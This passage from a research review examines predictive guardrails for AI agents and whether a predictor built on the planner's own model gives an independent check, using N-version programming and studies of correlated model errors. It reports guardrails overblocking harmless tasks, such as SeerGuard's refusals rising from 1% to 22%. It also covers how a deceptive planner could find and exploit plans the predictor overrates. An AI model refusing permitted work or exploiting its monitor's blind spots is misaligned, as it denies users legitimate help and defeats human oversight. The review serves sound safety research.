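*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; originally called Pro2Guard) describes a situation by a few yes-or-no facts chosen by experts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one situation followed another in recorded runs, and from these counts calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. The forecast starts from the current situation rather than a proposed action, so it describes how such runs usually continue. Like a safety critic's predictions, it can be wrong when a new planner behaves differently from the one in the recorded runs.

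DreamGuard predicts a compact code, much as Dreamer does. It uses the code to score the danger of the next action and the danger building up over the run. People can't read the forecast, but it takes only about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds per call for SafePred in the same tests.

| Guardrail and test | Harm, without → with | Useful work, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| SeerGuard, phone tasks, GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% of risky tasks carried out | 92% → 65% of low-risk tasks completed |
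| VANGUARD, AgentDojo | 16.6% → 5.4% of attacks succeed | 68% → 68% of tasks completed |
| SafeMCP, ToolEmu, GPT-4o | 58% → 1% of runs unsafe | 25% → 22% of tasks completed |
| ProbGuard, household tasks, asks agent to reconsider | Unsafe behaviour falls by 65% | Keeps 80% of completed tasks |
| ProbGuard, household tasks, halts agent | Unsafe behaviour falls by 94% | Keeps fewer |

SeerGuard's paper draws its bars for completed tasks in a chart, but the percentages also follow from its combined scores. These weight the refusal rate on risky tasks, $R$, against the completion rate on low-risk tasks, $C$. For GPT-5.1 without the guardrail,

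$$0.8R + 0.2C = 0.573, \qquad 0.5R + 0.5C = 0.703,$$

which gives $R = 0.49$ and $C = 0.92$. With the guardrail the two scores are 0.679 and 0.668, so $R = 0.69$ and $C = 0.65$. Refusals of low-risk tasks rose from 1% to 22%. SeerGuard therefore gained part of its safety by refusing harmless work, and whether that is a good bargain depends on how bad the prevented harms would have been.

VANGUARD's result looks better because task completion didn't fall. Averaged over four benchmarks, attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time with VANGUARD, 23.0% with other guardrails and 39.7% with none. However, only AgentDojo measured task completion, on 97 tasks. A variant trained with a different balance of rewards cut the attack success rate further, to 3.4% on three of the benchmarks, but completed only 46% of the AgentDojo tasks. The other benchmarks would not have revealed this overblocking.

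SafeMCP reduced the cost of running the agent by 38%, because the agent took fewer steps when it wasn't following dangerous paths. Its near-perfect safety on ToolEmu is partly due to training on data that used ToolEmu's tools. On Agent-SafetyBench, which it had not trained on, it raised safety from 31% to 78%. DreamGuard also did better on the benchmark it had trained on. It caught 96% of unsafe runs in held-out data from that benchmark, with a false-alarm rate of 4%, but 74% to 77% on three other benchmarks, with false-alarm rates of 10% to 29%.

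Two of these papers also tested what the forecast contributes. When Xiong and colleagues had VANGUARD judge runs without first writing its summary of what would happen next, successful attacks rose from 7.2% to 12.3% on three benchmarks, and completion fell from 68% to 56%. With a summary of what actually happened next, attacks fell to 5.2%. The model's own forecast therefore achieved about 70% of the reduction in attacks that the accurate summary did. Part of the loss without a summary may have occurred because VANGUARD was trained only with summaries.

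When Lin and colleagues had DreamGuard score the current state instead of the predicted one, it caught almost as many unsafe runs, but false alarms rose from 10% to 25%. Both results suggest that a forecast helps a guardrail distinguish risky actions from harmless ones, which a stricter threshold can't do.

### Optional and enforced forecasts

Zhao and colleagues compared different ways of using the same kind of forecast. They ran each of four planners with no predictor, with a predictor it could consult or ignore, and with a predictor that could block its actions and send them back for revision. The predictor used the same model as the planner. One benchmark, HarnessAudit, tests digital office work, with a safety score that starts at 100 and drops when the agent uses tools, accesses files or shares information without permission. The other, IS-Bench, tests household tasks, where safe success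 means finishing the task and passing the safety checks.

Each cell gives the score with no forecast, an optional forecast and an enforced one.

| Planner | Digital work: safety | Digital work: completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
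| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

Letting agents consult forecasts changed safety in digital work by between −3.4 and +2.6 points, which may be little more than chance. The three separate baselines that Zhao and colleagues report for Qwen3.5-27B range from 76.8 to 78.8. The household results are even noisier. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success there was 5.5 points lower when it could consult the predictor, even though it never did.

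Enforced forecasts raised safety in digital work for all four planners, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, and the gain for Qwen3.5-27B persisted when other models supplied the forecasts. Task completion barely changed for two planners and fell by 4.7 and 8.4 points for the others. In household tasks, safe success rose by nearly 13 points for Gemini, fell by 7 for GLM and changed little for the other two. The paper's title correctly says that predictive guardrails do not always make agents safer, but the results for digital work are more encouraging than it suggests.

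Enforcement used about 850,000 tokens per digital task, 6.3 times as many as running without a forecast. On household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many as without one. A company might accept this for a few irreversible actions, but probably not for every routine action, such as listing a directory.

Optional forecasts probably did little because planners seldom used them well. In digital work, planners consulted the predictor at least once in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their proposed action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%. In household tasks, no planner consulted the predictor in more than 16% of runs. Similarly, Qian and colleagues found that most agents gained nothing from free access to previews from an exact simulator.

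Some planners also treated a forecast of no risk as permission to act. In one run, an agent queried the predictor before filing a compliance report. The predictor forecast zero risk, the agent filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule.

### Accurate forecasts that miss the danger

Zhao and colleagues also used recorded runs to test seven predictors, which looked up to six actions ahead in digital work and three in household tasks. Several were right about most actions but missed many of the risky ones. Some less accurate models found risks more consistently, so choosing a predictor by accuracy could lead to a worse guardrail.

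Risk recall often fell beyond the first action. For Qwen3.5-27B in digital work, recall was lower at every later step than at the first, whether the model predicted step by step or directly, and with either set of rules. At the sixth step, step-by-step prediction was more accurate than direct prediction but had lower recall. But Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained specifically to predict environments, kept its recall fairly steady when predicting directly, and some recall curves in the household tasks recovered. Access to the task's full rules could improve recall.

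Part of the decline in recall is unavoidable in a test like this. The label for step five is based on whether the action the agent took at that step was risky, but the predictor sees only the action proposed at step one. Even a perfect model of the server couldn't predict whether the agent will delete the archive four steps later, because that depends on the planner. Low recall at long horizons therefore reflects both poor prediction of the environment and missing information about what the agent intends to do.

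### Scrambled explanations and reversed verdicts

Zhao and colleagues tested whether planners use the content of forecasts by altering the enforced forecasts in digital work. They removed the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text or filler, or garbled its key words. With irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains can persist when predictions are corrupted.

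That conclusion is too broad, because all four conditions changed only the explanation. The predictor's original verdict, risky or not risky, stayed in place, so the gate could still block actions judged dangerous. The experiment shows that a gate can prevent harm without a useful explanation, and that for Qwen the explanation mainly helped with completing tasks. An agent told only that its deletion was refused lacks the information that archiving the logs first would solve the problem. For Gemini, removing or spoiling the explanation generally reduced both safety and completion, so that planner seems to have used it.

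Another condition also reversed the verdict, so the gate passed what the predictor rated risky and blocked the rest. The table lists safety first and completion second.

| What the guardrail used | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
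| Result of a sandbox run | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed forecasts produced the highest safety scores of the four for every planner, including a perfect score for Gemini, but the agents did almost nothing. An agent that can't get past its first harmless steps rarely reaches the point where it could break a rule. Reversed forecasts would still make an unsafe guardrail. The predictor from the beginning of this report flagged 25 of 1,000 clean-up actions, 12 of them correctly. Reversed, it would pass those 25 and block the other 975, so almost half of the actions it let through would be harmful, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 when it isn't reversed.

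Reversing the verdicts also changes how many actions the gate blocks, so it can't isolate how much the normal gate improves safety by blocking the right ones. A better control would shuffle the verdicts among all the actions, which keeps the number blocked the same. If safety stayed as high as with the normal gate, the benefit would come from slowing the agent down.

### Replacing the forecast with the real result

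In the sandbox condition, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the current environment and checked the outcome against the rules. This removes prediction error for the immediate effect. Compared with the normal forecast, it improved Gemini's safety by 10 points and slightly raised completion, but safety was slightly lower for Qwen and GLM. Better one-step forecasts would therefore probably help Gemini's guardrail a good deal and do little for the other two.

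A sandbox shows only an action's immediate effects, and only the violations that the available checks can detect. A safe step doesn't guarantee that later steps will be safe, and violations remained in all three sets of runs.

Even a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. In one household run with normal forecasts, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. It proposed pouring again while the strip was still live. The predictor now put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring would manage the hazard. The guardrail allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

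## What must be separate for a predictor to be an independent check on a planner?

Zhao and colleagues built each predictor on the same model as the planner it checked. Such a predictor may share the planner's mistakes and approve plans it should reject. Several proposals for safer AI rely on separating prediction from planning, but they differ in what they separate.

### Three proposals that rely on separation

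Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes an "open agency" in place of a single agent that both plans and acts. Some models generate many plans, others criticize and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps with budgets and deadlines. The planners must write out their plans for the other models, so people can read them too. If a plan is badly explained, that is a good reason to reject it.

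Drexler stresses that an open agency separates roles, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of them. Its planner and critic could therefore have identical blind spots. He recommends diverse critics, and argues in a later comment that deliberate diversity can almost guarantee that AIs fail to collude. But models that share a blind spot can miss the same harm without colluding.

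Critics also object that the parts will either be too weak to matter or include one capable enough to bring back the whole problem of making AI safe. A comment on *The open agency model* adds that a system can drift towards bad results even if every part behaves well, as a company of good people can.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Scientist AI, which separates prediction from goals. It has a world model that generates causal theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that another AI's action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get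 around it.

LawZero, the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, has since worked out how to train such a predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) sets two main requirements. The training data must record most text as "someone wrote X" instead of "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write without imitating their goals. Training must also never reward a prediction for what happens after its release. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the second requirement with the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make it true. A predictor that learns only from a fixed dataset gets no reward for making its own predictions come true.

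The 2026 paper also proves a bound. Call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm too far. The probability that training produces one is at most

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, which rarely arise by chance. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because nothing in training favours such a pattern. Both claims still need testing, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments.

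Bengio and colleagues answer several objections, including that a model's stated reasons may not reflect what it has learned internally. They reply that the predictor must reason through explicit statements with consistent probabilities, but they accept that this solves only part of the problem.

The safety argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation, which is a more important limit for checking a planner. A predictor without goals can still fail to foresee an audit that its data never mention. The predictor could also share the planner's base model, because the 2025 paper's short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model.

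*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) separates three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Nobody has to trust the planner, because the proof can be checked regardless of what produced the plan. But the proof depends on the world model being accurate. If the model wrongly includes a second copy of the logs, the verifier can prove that deleting the only real copy is safe.

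### The chance that a bad plan gets through

A bad plan gets through only if the planner proposes it and the predictor misses it:

$$P(\text{bad plan passes}) = P(\text{planner errs}) \times P(\text{predictor misses} \mid \text{planner errs}).$$

Suppose that 5% of the planner's plans are harmful and that the predictor is wrong about 10% of all plans. If its mistakes are independent of the planner's, it misses 10% of the harmful plans, and $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5\%$ of all plans are harmful and get through. If it misses 60% of the planner's errors, the figure is $0.05 \times 0.60 = 3\%$. For 1,000 plans:

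| | Independent mistakes | 60% of the planner's errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans approved | 5 | 30 |
| Harmless plans blocked | 95 | 70 |
| Predictor's mistakes in total | 100 | 100 |

The predictor is 90% accurate in both columns. The worse one even raises fewer false alarms, so its users may prefer it.

An independent predictor that missed half of all harmful plans would let through 2.5%, which is still lower than 3%. A weaker predictor can therefore be the better check if it fails on different plans, though it may also block more harmless ones.

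### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this question with N-version programming, a method from the late 1970s in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new experiments with the method, now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. Proponents expected very high reliability because they assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

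John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and published their full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The instructions forbade the students to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

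Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while only about 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs.

Individual pairs of programs could be far worse. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and a California program that was right 99.9% of the time failed on all of them. As a check on the Virginia program, it would have had a conditional miss rate of up to 100%. The true rate could be lower, because two failing programs may give different wrong answers, which comparing them would reveal. A safety filter that answers only "safe" or "harmful" lacks this protection, because the only wrong answer it can give about a harmful plan is "safe".

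Some shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when they form an angle of 180 degrees.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their UCLA experiment, in which only one pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA papers counted identical faults but never tested whether programs failed on the same inputs. In Knight and Leveson's programs, seemingly unrelated faults had caused such shared failures. A NASA-led group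 that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later studied 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

That settles the dispute about independence, at least for small programs by students. A second program can still be useful. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some single programs. They also cite an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures, so its conditional miss rate in the formula above was about 30%.

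### Why hard cases make failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that failures coincide even if the developers have no influence on each other. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programs that developers might write that would fail on input $x$. Two programs drawn at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

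$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta) \ge E[\theta]^2.$$

The term $E[\theta]^2$ is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

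The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose that 5% of clean-up tasks are hard, perhaps because the harm appears only months later, and that a model gets each of these wrong with probability 0.81. It gets the other tasks wrong with probability 0.01. Its average error rate is 5%, so independence would predict that two such models are both wrong on 0.25% of tasks. The real figure is

$$0.05 \times 0.81^2 + 0.95 \times 0.01^2 \approx 3.3\%.$$

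The second model therefore repeats about 66% of the first one's errors, although neither has had any contact with the other.

### Choosing methods that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow two different methods, $A$ and $B$, each with its own difficulty function. The probability of a joint failure becomes

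$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the tasks that are hard for $A$ tend to be easy for $B$, the pair does better than independence would predict. In the clean-up example, everything depends on how far the two sets of hard tasks overlap:

| Overlap of the hard tasks | Both models wrong | Share of the planner's errors that the predictor repeats |
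|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.3% | 66% |
| Half | 1.7% | 34% |
| None | 0.09% | 1.8% |

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller found a negative covariance in experimental data, but only in a rather contrived case, and the covariance in Knight and Leveson's data was positive. Also, if one method is much less reliable than the other, a pair of programs made with different methods can be less reliable than two made with the better method.

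These formulas describe averages over many possible programs, so a company still has to measure the conditional miss rate of its own planner and predictor. The test must use the planner's own harmful plans, because examples from elsewhere may be easier to catch. If 5% of the planner's proposals are harmful, 1,000 proposals will include about 50 harmful plans. If the predictor misses 30 of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. If only one proposal in 1,000 is catastrophic, finding 50 examples would take about 50,000 proposals. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare.

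### What each kind of separation removes

A planner and a predictor can differ in at least five ways, and each difference removes some shared errors and leaves others.

| What is separate | Shared errors it can remove | Shared errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (a new training run on the same data) | Accidents of one training run | Whatever the data omit or get wrong |
| Pretraining data | Gaps and false claims in one collection | Misconceptions common in most writing; facts nobody recorded |
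| Objective | Overrating plans that earn reward; hidden goals | Honest ignorance; a rule missing from the specification |
| Context and evidence | False assumptions in the planner's history; one-sided summaries | Misreadings that both models would make of the same facts |
| Optimization pressure | Approvals that the planner found by searching for the predictor's mistakes | Blind spots that both had before any search |

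The networks in an ensemble usually differ in little more than their weights, so they share the same gaps in their training data. Using different pretraining data helps only if the data differ on the point in question. Models from two companies would both predict that the disk-repair tool destroys data if they had trained on the same misleading logs.

Separate objectives matter most if the planner might be deceptive. A predictor whose objective doesn't depend on the result has no incentive to hide the planner's deception, which is the main appeal of the Scientist AI. However, changing the predictor's objective doesn't give it facts or rules that it lacks.

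Separate context is easy to provide, and some evidence suggests it would help. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In a separate example, an agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges reading the unused evidence could catch most of the failures, although they didn't run such judges.

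The predictor needs its own access to the evidence. If the planner wrongly writes "backup verified" in its summary and the predictor reads only that summary, both will share the error, however different their weights are. A predictor that lists the files on the archive server can detect that the backup is missing.

Separation also has a disadvantage. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because separate development would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, a predictor without access to the rest of the plan can't predict whether files moved to a temporary folder will then be archived or deleted. A reasonable compromise is to give the predictor the remaining steps of the plan and the raw evidence, but not the planner's arguments that the plan is safe.

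Even if a predictor is separate from the planner in every other way, it can stop being an independent check when the planner is optimized against it, because the planner can search for plans that the predictor overrates. A company could use one predictor to choose plans or train the planner and keep a second for the final check, without letting the planner learn from the second one's results.

### When one model does both jobs

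A predictor that shares the planner's weights can still catch some of its errors, because the two jobs differ. The planner has to find a command that frees enough space, and may do so without considering the access records. The predictor is given one command and can be asked specifically whether any access records from before June will survive it. Judging a stated consequence may be easier still. In the text games described earlier, GPT-4 was much better at scoring a given state than at forecasting it. But this advantage depends on a correct forecast. If the forecast wrongly includes a remaining backup, a model judging it will approve the deletion.

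A fresh session also drops the assumptions the planner has committed to. If the planner guessed early on that a backup exists, that guess can affect every later step, but a predictor with the same weights may not make the same guess without that history.

Conventional software offers a parallel. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. This setup tolerated 82% of failures caused by software, because many faults appeared only in particular internal states, and the two copies were seldom in the same state. Other faults are more persistent. When researchers reran some of Knight and Leveson's programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail, the chance of another failure ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault.

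Suppose that 60% of the planner's errors come from something in its history and 40% from ignorance in its weights. If a fresh copy catches 90% of the first group and none of the second, its conditional miss rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 1 = 46\%.$$

If the planner errs on 5% of plans, 2.3% of all plans would be harmful and get through, less than half as many as with no check. Even if a fresh look caught every error in the first group, the figure would only fall to 2%. To lower it further, the predictor would need information that the weights don't contain, such as the company's rule on keeping access records.

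## Does a predictor built on the planner's own base model catch the planner's mistakes?

The 46% miss rate for a fresh copy of the planner came from invented inputs, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate. One experiment comes close to measuring it, and several others measure how often language models share mistakes when they answer questions, judge answers or review documents.

### Changing the predictor and keeping the planner

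Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-27B as the planner for digital office work and took the enforced forecasts from three different models. Each predictor has its own baseline run, in which the planner worked without forecasts.

| Predictor | Safety, without → with | Gain | Completion, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, the planner's own model | 76.8 → 85.1 | 8.3 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 78.8 → 81.5 | 2.7 | 84.1 → 83.0 |
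| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.4 → 81.1 | 3.7 | 84.8 → 82.3 |

The planner gained most from the predictor built on its own base model, Qwen, but this doesn't show that sharing a base model is better. Part of the difference in gains comes from the baselines, which should differ only by chance because all three used the same planner and no predictor. Measured against the baselines' average of 77.7, the gain is 7.4 points with Qwen and 3.9 and 3.4 with the other two models. Qwen's lead is smaller by this measure, and three baseline runs are too few to tell how much of the remaining lead is noise.

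Qwen3.5-27B may also be better than the other two at forecasting these particular violations, or it may flag more actions, which tends to raise the safety score even when the extra flagged actions are harmless. The planner might also follow advice more easily when its own model wrote it, which would be a real advantage but unrelated to catching mistakes.

The safety score doesn't measure how often Qwen and a predictor make the same mistakes. Measuring that would require knowing what share of Qwen's harmful proposals each predictor missed. A predictor could miss every mistake that stems from Qwen's blind spots and still raise the score by catching careless mistakes.

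When the planner was free to ignore the forecasts, safety fell by 3 to 6 points with each of the three predictors. For this planner, enforcing the forecasts affected safety more than the choice of predictor did.

### How alike the mistakes are

The remaining evidence is indirect, because it doesn't come from models that forecast the effects of actions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

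Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or an architecture. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture added about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models.

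Models from different developers can also give the same wrong answers. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. A company would have gained almost nothing by using one to check the other.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the conditional miss rate that matters for a safety check. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer to it with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy:

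$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and are each right 90% of the time. Independent models would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of questions. If these two agree on 94%, then $\kappa = 0.12/0.18 = 0.67$. They are both wrong on 7% of questions, so each repeats 70% of the other's errors.

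Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy. They also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The preference persisted across nine judges after the researchers corrected for accuracy. A predictor with the same bias would approve too many plans from a planner similar to itself.

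### What a second judge adds

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that decide which of two replies is better. Their main group consists of five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts, which makes ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\bar\rho = 0.206$. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average error of $n$ judges is

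$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\bar\rho\big],$$

whereas for independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The group is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.206 \approx 4.9$. The number describes how much independent evidence the votes contain, and doesn't say how accurate a majority vote will be.

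Some of these comparisons test the effect of a shared base model, and the results conflict. On one dataset, the same model given two different prompts produced fewer shared errors than different models did, but on another dataset it produced more. Two fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. For these small judges, a shared base model can increase shared errors, but two judges with the same base still make some different errors.

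Among the strongest models, sharing a developer made almost no difference to how correlated their errors were. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one.

That low correlation makes the small models look like good checks, but their accuracy matters too. If two judges have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and error correlation $\rho$, then

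$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = e_2 + \rho\,\frac{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}{e_1}.$$

The six frontier judges were right 89% of the time on average and the open-weight ones 66%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a rough idea of how each would do as a check on a frontier judge:

| Second judge | Repeats the first judge's errors | Objects to its correct verdicts |
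|---|---|---|
| Frontier, from another company | 48% | 6% |
| Small open-weight | 43% | 33% |
| Frontier, if errors were independent | 11% | 11% |

The small judge catches slightly more of the frontier judge's mistakes, but only because it disagrees so often. As a safety filter, it would also block a third of the harmless actions.

High error correlations among accurate judges may partly reflect wrong reference labels. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong, and that two judges are actually right 96% of the time and fail independently. Both will usually disagree with the wrong labels, so each will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46. Wrong labels can therefore have a large effect on the correlation among accurate judges, even though Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels barely changed it among their ten weaker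 judges.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Such errors in the answer keys of hard tests probably make the measured similarity of the best models somewhat too high.

A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with decision models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, much like an outcome predictor. On 84 of the most confident errors of a decision model called Jev, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For another decision model,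 Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

Many of Jev's confident errors were on cases where human raters disagreed, so some may not be clear mistakes. Still, sending a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by only 2.7 points at most over the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. This method didn't send the confident errors to the language model, which would have repeated most of them.

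### A different reviewer or a better one?

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

Song's counts also give an approximate conditional miss rate, which is how often one review misses an error that another has missed. The first Claude review missed 94 errors. Of those, the other Claude review missed 91% (it found 8) and GPT-5.4 missed 69% (it found 29). GPT-5.4 found 63% of the errors that the first review had found but only 31% of those it had missed, so errors that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the other.

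But GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. Alone, it found 64 errors, while three Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29. A fairer test of diversity compares the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces for which both GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points isn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Most of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews could therefore have come from GPT-5.4's greater skill.

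A weaker model from a different company gave no such advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an $F_1$ score of 24.0%, compared with 28.6% for Claude.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The texts were in Korean, and a program scored the reviews partly by matching Korean keywords. In the run that produced the main figures, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Claude also planted the errors deliberately, in separate sessions. A model may recognize a mistake it made on purpose more easily than one that comes from a gap in its knowledge, so the experiment could understate how much worse a real planner is at catching mistakes when it reviews its own work.

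### The same false premise

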